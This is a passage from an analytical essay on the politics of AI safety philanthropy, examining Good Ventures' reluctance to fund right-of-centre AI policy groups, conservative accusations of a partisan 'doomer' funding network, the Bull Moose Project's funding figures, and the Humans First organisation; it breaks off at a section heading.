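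Berger's post did include a rule that could affect conservative groups. In future, Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for grants that might draw on Good Ventures' limited "bandwidth", meaning its leaders' capacity to deal with the consequences of a grant. Suppose two institutes each ask for $500,000 and staff expect the same reduction in risk from both. One is an uncontroversial university centre, and the other is a conservative advocacy group whose statements on immigration regularly make the news. Berger's rule would require a larger expected reduction in risk from the advocacy group, because its grant would take up the donors' attention as well as their money. The same would apply to a loud left-wing group if its statements troubled the donors equally.

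### Moskovitz's own reasons

Dustin Moskovitz explained himself at length in the comments under Berger's post. He later deleted his account, and the forum now labels those comments "anonymous". The label alone does not identify him, because other people's comments also carry it, according to the show notes to *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*.

The evidence of authorship is better for the most important comments. A forum profile page under Moskovitz's name reproduces the ones about political retribution, conviction and control over grants. In one, he refers to his "early comment" about "attack surface", which identifies him as the author of an anonymous comment on why he would not explain individual decisions. Another participant in the thread quoted several more remarks as his. A few others can be attributed to him only by their content, such as first-person accounts of the foundation's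 grants.

Moskovitz wrote that almost every cause the foundation supported took some of his energy, and that causes he only half believed in took more. His example was insect welfare, which he had thought about for a long time and still was not convinced deserved support ahead of chickens, cows and pigs. The sums were small, but the number of such areas kept growing. He had deferred to other people's judgement "for a really long time, until it became too much", and he now preferred that somebody who felt strongly about insects take over.

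In the same comment, he described "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work" and called that work "a stressful side hustle". He offered this as an example of a burden he was willing to bear because he had conviction about the political work, not as a reason for avoiding conservative groups. He did not say whose retribution he feared, but he probably meant Republicans, since his large gifts had gone to Democrats. A donor who feared Republicans might just as well fund more conservative groups for protection. The stress could still have hurt those groups indirectly, by leaving him less energy for any grant he would have to defend.

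His worry looks more plausible two years later. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Attacking a movement's ideas is still very different from punishing one donor for campaign gifts.

Moskovitz cared most about being answerable for what he paid for. "I do want agency over our grants," he wrote, adding that everyone else had framed the debate as one about reputation. He no longer wanted to wake up and find that he had paid for a platform for somebody he "personally loathe[d]." In another comment, evidently his, he wrote that people in San Francisco blamed the couple for supporting Chesa Boudin, a progressive district attorney whom voters later recalled. The foundation had made a grant in 2019, for unrelated work, to a group that supported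 Boudin in later years. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but a public clarification helped only a little.

The Boudin case matters because the embarrassment came from the left. Moskovitz learned from it that people would blame him for whatever his grantees did later, and he cited it when someone suggested that he give money to an independent body and let it choose the grants. If this is how he thinks, he has reason to be wary of any group whose future allies he can't predict, which would often include conservative advocacy groups and criminal-justice campaigns.

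Moskovitz admitted that reputation was a factor. He first agreed with a commenter who thought that he and Tuna objected to things that hurt their reputation or were "weird" in ways that caused other problems. When people kept repeating only the part about reputation, he withdrew his agreement and said they had misunderstood him. Mathers had offered two explanations for turning down right-wing projects, sincere disagreement and a wish to stay influential among Democrats. The comments make a third more plausible, which is that Moskovitz was tired of defending grants he had not chosen and did not believe in. They do not rule out the second, because he said he had a limited supply of political influence. None of the comments discusses a conservative AI policy group.

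He also wrote that many Open Philanthropy employees disagreed with him and agreed with Habryka, and he accepted that his decisions had produced a "chilling effect" among them. He had not intended this and said he would try to reduce it.

### The update of October 2025

On 1 October 2025 Berger wrote in the old thread that Good Ventures would now consider more kinds of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case for the time being. It would also consider a couple of other small areas, such as research on humanity's long-run future. Berger hoped that his organisation would work out more clearly what interested Good Ventures and share that. Because his organisation was working increasingly with other donors, he did not think any of this was "a huge update", and he asked to hear about the most promising projects whether or not they suited Good Ventures.

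The update confirms that the range had been narrower before, but it does not mean that the limits had gone. In the same comment, Berger wrote that Good Ventures was open to *supporting* the work on digital minds that his staff recommended, whereas it was open to *considering* more work on right-of-centre policy. The adviser's appeal for new AI safety donors, also from October 2025, still listed conservative groups among those that might not suit Good Ventures.

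Deciding case by case lets funders consider good proposals that a fixed rule would exclude, but it gives would-be founders little guidance. Someone deciding whether to leave a job in a Republican senator's office to start an AI institute cannot know whether the decision will depend on the institute's position on AI regulation, its other causes, or a board member whom the donors dislike.

Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (July 2026) announced that Watney would take over US AI policy from Muehlhauser, who had helped to recruit him. Watney had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a nonpartisan think tank. Before that, he had worked at the free-market R Street Institute and Mercatus Center, and at the Progressive Policy Institute, which is close to moderate Democrats. He said the work needed "a rare balance of ambition and pluralism".

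Given his career, Watney probably knows people on the right whom Muehlhauser's team did not, so more conservative proposals may come in. But his job is with the adviser, and Good Ventures still decides whether to fund what he recommends. The announcement does not include any of the clearer parameters that Berger had hoped to share.

### Whether a donor may refuse

Few of the critics thought that Moskovitz and Tuna had a duty to fund conservatives. Jason wrote that it was generally wrong to criticise donors for declining to fund things that conflict with their values. A person who gives nothing to AI policy breaks no obligation to a conservative think tank, and it would be odd if giving to somebody else created one. Moskovitz told Habryka that he had long accepted that he would not live up to Habryka's values and was "only trying to get back into integrity with my own".

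A commenter in the 2024 thread offered a philosophical version of this defence. The commenter suggested that Moskovitz believed a person should take responsibility for the consequences of his actions and do a few things well, even if spreading money more widely might do more good on paper. Moskovitz replied that what he endorsed explained some of it, but not everything.

The defence is weaker for a donor who also wants to do the most good. Berger has praised funding any opportunity that clears the cost-effectiveness bar, and under that approach distaste for a grantee doesn't count against it. If staff expect a conservative institute to reduce AI risk by more per dollar than the last grant on their list, a donor who turns it down gives up some safety for his own comfort. Good Ventures accepted a loss of this kind in 2024 when it acknowledged the opportunities it was passing up.

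Moskovitz had an answer to this as well. In a comment that another participant attributed to him, he wrote that he had disagreed with outcomes too often to trust grantees by default, and that he did not sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgement either. A donor who doubts the staff's estimate of a grant's benefits is not choosing comfort over safety by refusing it, because he does not believe the grant would improve safety. But this reply does not justify refusing a group that he agrees would be effective.

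Sometimes a donor has a better reason than distaste to refuse a group over its other causes, because a grant can free up money for them. Suppose a conservative institute already spends $300,000 a year of its own money on AI policy and also campaigns to reduce immigration, which Good Ventures' donors have spent money to increase. If Good Ventures takes over the AI budget, the institute can move its $300,000 to the immigration campaign, and the grant funds no extra AI work. A donor can reasonably refuse on those grounds. If the institute would have no AI programme without the grant, it has no AI money to move, and refusing comes closer to penalising it for its opinions. The same reasoning applies to progressive groups whose other campaigns the donors oppose, and a donor who applied it only to conservative groups would need to justify the difference.

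### What a dominant funder owes the people it turns down

Jason's criticism was that a funder as important to its field as Good Ventures needs to be fairly open about any niche it won't fund, so that the rest of the field can adjust. For example, he argued, someone who cares about such a niche might leave direct work for a well-paid job in order to donate if they knew Good Ventures wouldn't fund it. He added that anyone thinking of moving into the niche also needs to know whether "the 800-pound gorilla funder" will be closed to them.

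The strength of this argument depends partly on whether Muehlhauser is right that good proposals are scarce. If millions of dollars are waiting for good right-of-centre proposals, John should start his group, and a salary donated to the cause would only add to money that nobody can spend. If money is short, he could lose years because nobody told him about the limit. Even if Muehlhauser is right, John would want to know about it. A group can start on $500,000 from smaller donors, but if it does well it may need several million a year, and then it will matter whether the field's biggest donor is available.

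Moskovitz wrote that he was saying less because people in effective altruism treated every explanation as an opening for more demands. He described their attitude as "give an inch, fight a mile" and said he would "choose to be less legible instead". Republican officials could also point to a published political limit whenever a Good Ventures grantee asked for a meeting, and a limit with unclear boundaries would look firmer in print than it was.

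These are stronger reasons against publishing a list of excluded views than against telling a serious applicant, early and in private, that Good Ventures is unlikely to fund them. Open Philanthropy went some way towards this by inviting everyone to apply and offering strong proposals to other funders. That helps founders who apply, but not people who have heard that conservatives need not bother. A vague limit that became public only under questioning would tend to spread that impression. Berger's promise to share clearer parameters suggests that he also saw some value in openness.

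Political theorists have asked more broadly whether one family should have this much influence over public policy. Tuna and Moskovitz have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS, which presented its interview with Tuna in the context of growing doubts about philanthropy's legitimacy. The Stanford political scientist Rob Reich, one of the best-known writers on those doubts, interviewed Tuna on stage in 2025. They discussed how to choose causes, the limits of measuring impact and how to bring donors together, according to Good Ventures' *Speaking & Writing*.

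In *Just Giving* (2018), Reich argues that a large foundation turns private wealth into public influence without answering to voters or customers. The public also helps to pay for it through tax breaks on gifts to foundations. This weakens the defence that donors may do as they like with their own money. Reich still sees a role for foundations. He thinks they can add variety by paying for public goods that a majority would not vote for, and can run long, risky experiments that governments and companies avoid. He puts more weight on the experiments, because the variety that foundations add reflects the tastes of rich people.

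Good Ventures does well by Reich's second standard. It paid for work on AI risk years before most governments took an interest, which a foundation that had to please every constituency could hardly have done. It does less well by the argument from variety. Many foundations with different prejudices may together support many kinds of group, but where one foundation supplies most of the money, whatever it avoids will be underfunded. On this view the remedy is more large funders, since variety doesn't require any single foundation to be balanced.

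Muehlhauser also hoped for several AI funders as big as Good Ventures, with different strengths and strategies. More such funders may emerge. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) interviewed Berger about a surge of new wealth into giving. If some of it reaches AI policy from donors with other politics, Good Ventures' preferences, and its silence about them, will matter less. Until then, Jason's request is modest. The donors would remain free to refuse, but they would lose some privacy and face a number of unpleasant arguments.

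### People who want tighter limits

Some people think Open Philanthropy is already too willing to associate with the right. In November 2025 a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum criticised it for sponsoring Abundance 2025, a conference held in Washington that September. The "abundance" movement wants governments to make it easier to build homes and infrastructure and to do science. One panel included Charles Lehman, who works at a conservative think tank and had argued for "deportation abundance". The commenter worried about political risk to effective altruism, which had already suffered from the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of its biggest donors.

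The commenter had also blamed Open Philanthropy for WelcomeFest, a different event that it had not sponsored, but it was a listed sponsor of Abundance 2025. Lehman describes himself as outside the abundance coalition, so the organisers had invited someone who disagreed with them.

A Canadian who posts as Yarrow and votes for the left-wing New Democratic Party defended the sponsorship. Yarrow argued that Democrats have to make deals with Republicans and win over people who voted for Trump, so any serious American policy conference will include speakers whose views some of the audience find offensive. Yarrow was much less forgiving of Manifest, the forecasting conference, where the writer Curtis Yarvin had hosted an afterparty. Yarvin wants to replace American democracy with a kind of monarchy. Yarrow thought the median Republican would find such ideas repugnant, and did not see how associating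 with them could help Manifest build a coalition.

Under Yarrow's distinction, a donor could fund an AI-policy group whose views he dislikes if Republican legislators listen to it, because a law needs those legislators' votes. The same reasoning would not justify funding a provocateur with no following in Congress. Moskovitz's published complaints mostly concern the second kind of case. He blamed rationalists for "decoupling", the habit of judging an idea separately from the person who holds it and from that person's other beliefs, which he thought made room for people on the fringe. He wrote that he could not control the community's norms, but "I can control whether I fuel it".

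The commenter accepted most of Yarrow's argument but objected that conservative AI think tanks such as the Foundation for American Innovation, which has received an exit grant, were probably speeding up the AI race overall. If this is correct, a funder who cares only about AI risk should be wary of these groups whether or not their speakers are offensive, and just as wary of a progressive group that wants faster AI development. The objection also gives Muehlhauser's team a reason that no critic could fairly call partisan for turning down a conservative proposal.

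A LessWrong commenter defended AI safety advocates' focus on the Democratic Party before the 2024 election as a matter of tactics. The commenter thought Trump would follow the money on AI, and that the people who wanted faster development had more of it. Advocates could therefore succeed only if the Democrats won, and were right to put their effort into that outcome. When the Democrats lost, groups that had taken this approach had few allies in the White House or the Republican Congress. Muehlhauser expected the result to lead Good Ventures' grantees to spend more of their time with Republicans.

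## The conservative critique: bipartisan outreach as cover for a partisan network

Many conservatives outside effective altruism distrust this kind of outreach. They see a Democratic network that sought Republican allies after losing an election. The Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group for Trump's "America First" politics, made this accusation in an April 2026 report. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), the group counted about six lobbyists and lobbying firms with Republican ties and claimed that effective altruists had hired them as "cover". It accused the movement of employing "enough Republicans to claim bipartisanship" while its donors, staff and policy agenda stayed overwhelmingly Democratic.

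### Access without influence

The critics are right about the main donor's politics and largely right about the staff's. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* puts Moskovitz's political donations at $135 million, all to Democrats. Muehlhauser himself wrote that most people in AI governance were left of centre. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left, though it covered the whole movement rather than the staff of American policy groups.

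The critics argue that these people set the agenda themselves and that the Republicans they hire afterwards only promote it. Suppose an institute with twenty employees, nearly all Democrats, decides that companies should need a licence to train the largest AI models. It then hires a Republican lobbying firm, which arranges meetings with a dozen senators' offices and advises the institute to talk about national security instead of regulation. The senators hear from a Republican, but no Republican had any say over the proposal. The charge would fail if the institute had hired a Republican research director who persuaded it to support voluntary testing instead of licensing, because that hire would have changed the policy.

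Bull Moose worries that the network understands Republicans well enough to get what it wants from them, whereas Akash had worried that left-leaning staff understood Republicans too poorly to persuade them.

Half a dozen lobbyists are weak evidence for this. Washington groups routinely hire lobbyists from the party in power, and clients seldom let lobbyists decide what to ask for. The hires are compatible with bipartisanship in the usual sense. They would count against the bigger claim that conservatives have helped decide what the network wants, but to disprove it, Bull Moose would need to know how particular groups arrived at their proposals, for instance whether Republican employees objected to a draft and were overruled.

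Bull Moose also complains that the network has begun copying SB 53, California's AI safety law, in Utah, Nebraska, Florida, Georgia and Tennessee. Republicans dominate all five legislatures, so no such bill could pass without their votes. This may be evidence of effective lobbying, but it fits poorly with the group's argument that the network's agenda serves Democrats.

In the report's press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, the group's president, Aiden Buzzetti, adds that effective altruist organisations "have blocked the hiring of Republicans". His statement is consistent with the report only if he means staff jobs and the report refers to outside contractors, and he gives no example of a Republican who was turned away.

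### Sacks, Weiss-Blatt and the billion dollars

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, had brought the idea of a hidden network to a wide audience some months earlier. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks posted on X in November 2025 about a "Doomer Industrial Complex", by which he meant a network of groups that effective altruist billionaires pay to frighten the public about AI. Sacks argued that their "propaganda money" had manufactured Americans' distrust of the technology, and he cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

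Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has spent years mapping organisations that warn about AI. She has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium, and she traces much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz; Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype; Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX. She calls Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest donor and describes the movement as "top down".

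Her total of more than $1 billion depends on including $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. In a post reproduced by *Test Information Space*, an online collection of bookmarks, she explains that two earlier summaries of public data left this money out and arrived at $500 million and $883 million. Adding it raises those totals to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, so the institute accounts for 57% and 43% of the money, respectively. Her post does not separate what the institute had received from what it had spent, so the total is a poor measure of spending to influence the public.

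The total covers efforts to study the risk as well as to publicise it. The billion includes a grant for research on how to make AI models follow instructions, though hardly any poll respondent will have heard of that grant.

Weiss-Blatt objects to the movement's ideas as much as its money. Her Techdirt article *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* traces the movement's shift from mosquito nets, for which the press praised it, to fears of an AI catastrophe. In a later piece, on *nirit.weiss-blatt's Techdirt Profile*, she says a documentary about AI makes the most extreme campaigners look moderate. She cites the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

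Nobody seriously disputes that the funding is concentrated, and Coefficient said so when it appealed for more donors. Compact, a political magazine, reports that six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism gave out $1.25 billion in 2025. The disagreement is over whether groups that share a funder coordinate. A funder that picks groups worried about AI will have grantees that say similar things even if they never communicate. Weiss-Blatt's map puts hundreds of separate university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs into one ecosystem, and Roytburg points out that these use similar language but do not necessarily coordinate.

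Sacks's poll numbers cannot support his conclusion. China and the United States differ in their politics, press and economies, and any of these differences could affect how people feel about a new technology. A fairer comparison would be between the United States and other rich democracies where these donors have spent much less. If people there are equally wary, the money can explain little of the American figure.

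His claim that organised persuasion exists is better supported. According to TWiST Ticker's *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation, the Future of Life Institute, the British nonprofit ControlAI and the Seismic Foundation have worked with influencers to spread warnings that superintelligent AI could subjugate or destroy humanity.

It is less clear how far such campaigns have changed people's minds. In 2025 Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people feared cheating, bias and job losses, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. By September 2026, according to Forlini, a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The campaigns may have contributed to this, but the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had also issued loud warnings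 that month. Trump officials had been attacking the movement, and a Pentagon account had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", yet hostility to AI seems to have grown in the meantime. If so, a government with a very large audience could not easily move opinion its way, which is a reason to doubt that a few nonprofits had moved it so far the other way.

An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied to Sacks that the organization valued technological progress and supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks. Adelstein replied more directly that a serious risk does not become less serious because some wealthy people agree about it. He is right about the risk, but his reply does not address Sacks's claim about why the public believes in it.

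The accusation has since become more elaborate. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleges a "premeditated effort", through political committees, philanthropies and research groups, to win public support for a government-ordered slowdown. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) makes a similar complaint about organisations that present themselves as independent.

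### What the Bull Moose figures count

These critics' largest figures come from Bull Moose, whose report says that a small circle of donors has already deployed $5.9 billion and committed another $37.8 billion, for the $43 billion in its title. It also counts more than $611 million in political giving, 99.8% of it to Democrats. The report appeared during a dispute between the Trump administration and Anthropic. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated the company a security risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic had sued.

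About two-thirds of the $5.9 billion, or $3.9 billion, came from Coefficient Giving grants. That money cannot all have gone to AI, let alone to party politics. The Washington Examiner describes the $5.9 billion as six years of spending, and Coefficient gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025. Even at that rate for all six years, its AI safety grants would total $2.4 billion.

The most likely explanation is that Bull Moose counted Coefficient's grants for every cause. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes $37.8 billion as nearly ten times what Coefficient had given in its entire history, which puts its total giving at a little under $4 billion. That total includes grants for malaria nets, animal welfare and scientific research. Transformer, an AI news site, discloses that Coefficient is its main funder, but it had no obvious reason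 to get this number wrong. The summary of Bull Moose's report does not itemise the other $2 billion.

The $37.8 billion figure also appears in Transformer's article, as an estimate of what Anthropic's seven co-founders might one day give away. Each has pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Forbes had estimated that each owned about 1.8% of the company, which investors valued at $380 billion in February 2026. On those figures, each founder's stake was worth $6.84 billion, and 80% of it was $5.47 billion. Transformer rounded this down to $5.4 billion and multiplied by seven to get $37.8 billion. Without the rounding, the total would have been $38.3 billion, so Bull Moose very probably took its number from Transformer or from someone who had made the same calculation.

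That money makes up 86% of the $43 billion, but nobody had given it yet. It depends on Anthropic's share price and on seven people honoring their pledges, which are not promises to any party. Transformer thought some of the money from Anthropic's founders and staff would go to AI safety groups and political campaigns, and much might go to charities that distribute bed nets and vaccines. Bull Moose calls it "politically aligned philanthropic capital". Buzzetti's press release rounds it up to $40 billion and describes it as pledged to a "fight to manipulate American public opinion".

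The $611 million is harder to interpret because the group's own documents are inconsistent. According to the report's summary, 99.8% of it went to Democrats, which would leave only about $1.2 million for everybody else. The press release applies that percentage only to donations from Anthropic's founders, board and employees. The New York Post, quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, reported that the $611 million went to candidates, groups that hide their donors and AI safety organisations such as the Future of Life Institute, and applied the 99.8% to the candidates. If the Post is right, part of the money was not party-political.

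Moskovitz's $135 million, 22% of the $611 million, bears most directly on the neutrality of Coefficient's grants. Bull Moose's other named donors include LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, who do not control Good Ventures. The summary also attributes Moskovitz's personal gifts to Coefficient, his adviser, by stating that Coefficient "distributed" the grants "while making" the $135 million in donations.

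The boldest claim is in the press release, where Buzzetti writes that the groups have spent $6 billion "totally in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". He seems to have rounded up the $5.9 billion and described all of it in terms that fit only part. If the total includes the $611 million, as the Examiner's description suggests, political giving is about a tenth of it. A conservative could reasonably call some of the remaining grants left-wing, such as the criminal justice grants that Fox News has attacked, but not the grants for malaria nets.

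Buzzetti also calls the groups "backed by Anthropic". This is wrong for most of the money, because Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook and Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety before Anthropic existed. But there are personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The company has also given $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules, and its employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four Democratic candidates. Bull Moose could have used these facts to make a sound case about political money at Anthropic without relying on the $43 billion.

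### Who pays the critics

Bull Moose is a 501(c)(4), according to the encyclopedia entry *Bull Moose Project*, so it does not have to name its donors. Bull Moose Project's *Quarterly Update, Q2 2026* (2026) thanks supporters for funding its largest expansion to date but names none of them. Pixel Envy, a technology blog, reports that the group shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees and to which Trump gave $1 million. These ties place Bull Moose firmly in Trump's camp but do not show who paid for the report.

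Pixel Envy goes further and treats Bull Moose as an ally of OpenAI in a fight with Anthropic over who will write the rules for AI. Like much of the industry, the group wants a federal law that overrides state AI laws. But its other campaigns fit poorly with the idea that it is a front for a technology company. It has asked candidates to refuse donations from large technology companies, applauded a Texas law regulating app stores and supported the return of an antitrust bill aimed at the biggest online platforms. Without a list of donors, one can say only that Bull Moose and part of the AI industry agree about federal law. Effective altruists could fairly ask for the same caution when someone finds that they agree with a conservative group.

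Some other critics have more visible interests. According to Nonzero's *The David Sacks Problem(s)*, the New York Times reported that Sacks helped shape policies that benefited his friends and many of his own technology investments. Sacks called the Times article a "nothing burger" and published a long letter from a defamation lawyer. An investor wary of regulation can still be right about who funds AI safety groups, but his interest is a reason to check his figures.

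The industry also has its own campaign. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that the super PAC Leading the Future was putting $100 million behind AI-friendly politicians of both parties and would follow Sacks's position on regulation. Its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The New York Post quoted the head of its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, alongside Bull Moose's figures, without telling readers who funded him.

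Build American AI has been accused of using the methods that Sacks objects to. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a press release from an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, cites a Wired investigation into undisclosed advertising and accuses Build American AI of using outside vendors to recruit "left-of-center" influencers. If that is accurate, a group close to the Trump administration's position was paying people its opponents would trust, which is what Bull Moose accuses effective altruists of doing on the right.

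### Humans First

The small organisation Humans First is the best test of the infiltration charge because people on every side agree about its origins. Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal incorporated it in California. Both worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, and according to the Washington Examiner, Humans First grew out of one of the centre's projects. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, by the conservative publisher Jordan Schachtel, reports that the centre has received more than $12 million from Coefficient, and that Zhang and Agarwal set up a companion lobbying body two months after incorporating Humans First.

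Humans First initially called itself nonpartisan. Its co-founders included Joe Allen, an associate of Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. In March 2026 the group held a meeting in a New York church hall, where Allen represented Trump's supporters. One of the organisers was Jeremy Ornstein, who had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a group opposed to Trump.

Exactly a month later, Humans First abandoned its cross-party approach and relaunched as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer. She had risen through the Tea Party, the anti-government protest movement of the Obama years, and had helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. Kremer told the Examiner that the cross-party version "just wasn't going to work" because the left and the right use different language and organise differently.

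On 18 May the group released a letter to Trump signed by more than 60 of his loyalists, including Bannon. The signatories asked the White House to require a government review of the most powerful AI models before their release, as the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* reports. Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to give the government early access to their models, and the proposal would make a version of that arrangement compulsory.

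Schachtel called all this "astroturf", a paid campaign that poses as a grassroots one. He pointed out that before the relaunch, nearly everyone on the group's Instagram account worked for an organisation aligned with effective altruism, and that the group's website did not mention the founders. He thought the relaunch had changed only "the wrapper on a product", and that the product was censorship, because institutions without conservatives would write and enforce the safety standards.

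That last argument doesn't fit the May letter well, because the letter would give the power of review to Trump's own administration. Schachtel could reply that a later Democratic president would inherit that power, but giving it to Trump first would be a strange choice for people secretly working to give progressives control of AI.

Kremer rejected the accusation. She said that Moskovitz had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years and that Humans First had separated from the centre before she joined. "We have not taken any money from him," she said, adding that she did not know him and was busy raising funds. Her statement doesn't contradict Schachtel's $12 million figure, which is an undated running total. It also leaves open whether Humans First has taken money from other wealthy funders of AI safety work, because she did not say who her donors were.

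The Examiner writes that "early funding" came from Open Philanthropy, but its wording could refer to the centre or to Humans First. If Kremer is right about the dates, it more likely refers to the centre. Coefficient's money would then have helped build an organisation whose employees later started Humans First, which is a much weaker connection than a grant to Humans First itself.

Moskovitz is also very unlikely to have wanted this result, since a large Democratic donor would have little reason to welcome an organiser of the January 6 rally. If his money did contribute, Humans First has caused him the same kind of trouble as the Boudin grant did.

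Schachtel's other complaint against the founders still stands. They started a movement for "everyday people" without making it plain that they worked for an AI safety organisation, and readers who learned this later had reason to feel misled. The relaunch fits two explanations equally well. The founders may have found that a joint campaign of left and right could not hold together, or somebody may have noticed that a conservative label gives a group more access in a Republican Washington. Records of who chose Kremer and who paid the group's bills that April would help to decide between them.

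### The funders' bind

Habryka and Schachtel accuse the same network of opposite faults. Habryka thinks Good Ventures avoids the right and so makes AI safety a left-wing cause, while Schachtel thinks the network's money supports a group on the right. If Coefficient recommends no conservative groups, it strengthens Habryka's case and Bull Moose's description of a donor class that gives only to one side. If it recommends many, each grant can be added to a map like Weiss-Blatt's.

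Referring a conservative group to a different donor, as Muehlhauser's team did, only partly addresses the criticism. Bull Moose accuses the network of using intermediaries to "launder donor intent", and a referral from Coefficient to a less well-known philanthropist could look like an example. From the left, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that the movement's circle of concern "increasingly ends at other effective altruists", so funding only familiar groups would not satisfy outside critics either.

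The two risks are worse for some grants than for others. A conservative think tank that has existed for twenty years and receives $300,000 of its $3 million budget from Good Ventures, for example, could lose the grant and carry on, so the donor has little power over what it says. Its members can also judge its AI work against its record on other subjects. A new group whose entire $300,000 budget comes from the same donor has neither that independence nor a record. The charge of infiltration is far more plausible against the new group, especially if it hides the grant.

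Open disclosure would therefore help, but its drawbacks fall mostly on the conservative group, because rivals can quote the grant to every Republican office the group hopes to persuade. For this reason, Coefficient's argument that these groups do better with right-of-centre donors makes sense, even if it also suits a donor who would rather not fund them.

### Telling sincere concern from bought concern

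The most useful evidence of whether money changed a person's views is what they believed before it arrived. Schachtel, though suspicious, concedes that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck might fairly be seen as sincere, because both had spent years warning about Silicon Valley's power and about transhumanism, the ambition to alter human beings through technology. He writes that the coalition's architects did not build these views but "harvested them." If he is right, the money bought publicity for opinions the two men already held. Critics can still object to that, but it differs from paying people to change their minds.

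Bannon and Beck also signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which followed a meeting of about 90 political and civic leaders in New Orleans that January. Schachtel blames the Future of Life Institute for engineering it. The signatories include the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders, as well as the American Federation of Teachers and the Progressive Democrats of America. An AI safety group can pay for a meeting and draft a text, but these organisations have their own members and donors, and would be slow to sign something those supporters disliked.

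Disagreement with a supposed funder is also evidence of a group's independence. *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Humans First had published an "America First AI Policy" platform. Many AI safety groups already favoured export controls, so that part of the platform is weak evidence of independence. The visa restrictions are stronger evidence, because Good Ventures' donors have spent money to increase immigration. A front group might adopt a position its backers dislike in order to look convincing, but it would then be campaigning against something they had paid for.

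Kremer's reasons for wanting regulation also differ from those of the people who founded her group. She talks about chatbots that manipulate children or help adults commit crimes or kill themselves, while the Center for AI Safety is best known for warning about extinction. But she proposes that the government check the most powerful models before release, which is much closer to what AI safety groups have long wanted and isn't an obvious way to stop chatbots from manipulating children. This suggests that her concerns are her own and that the AI safety movement supplied at least part of the policy.

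Willingness to take a personal risk for an opinion is also some evidence of sincerity. Toldi (2026) noted in *Nonprofit Wants Guardrails and a 'Humans First' Approach to A.I*, which introduced a Fox News Radio episode on the subject, that Trump was dismissing the alarm about AI by September. Anyone whose career depends on Trump's goodwill was taking a risk by continuing to ask for controls. Supporting regulation was also not clearly better paid than opposing it. Leading the Future raised $125 million in 2025, while Public First, the network set up to oppose it, hoped to raise at least $50 million. A conservative motivated only by money could have done well by offering to defend the industry, and Kremer claims that many have.

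Supporters' names are weaker evidence, because a group with money can collect them quickly. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reports that Build American AI spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements and collected at least 500,000 sign-ups, or roughly a dollar a name. Those who signed may well agree that America should beat China in AI. But half a million sign-ups are weaker evidence of grassroots support than a few thousand people who each donate $20 or spend an evening at a meeting. Humans First could answer its critics by publishing how much of its money since April has come from small donors and who gave the rest.

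## Grants to conservative groups outside AI

Open Philanthropy funded policy work at a prominent conservative organisation years before the argument over AI policy. Between 2016 and 2021 it recommended five grants to the foundation of the American Conservative Union, which hosts the Conservative Political Action Conference (CPAC), a large annual gathering of the American right. The grants supported a centre that tried to persuade conservatives to support criminal justice reform. They totalled $993,000: $200,000 in 2016, $206,000 in 2017, $212,000 in 2018, $225,000 in 2019 and $150,000 in 2021.

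### Why the funder wanted Pat Nolan

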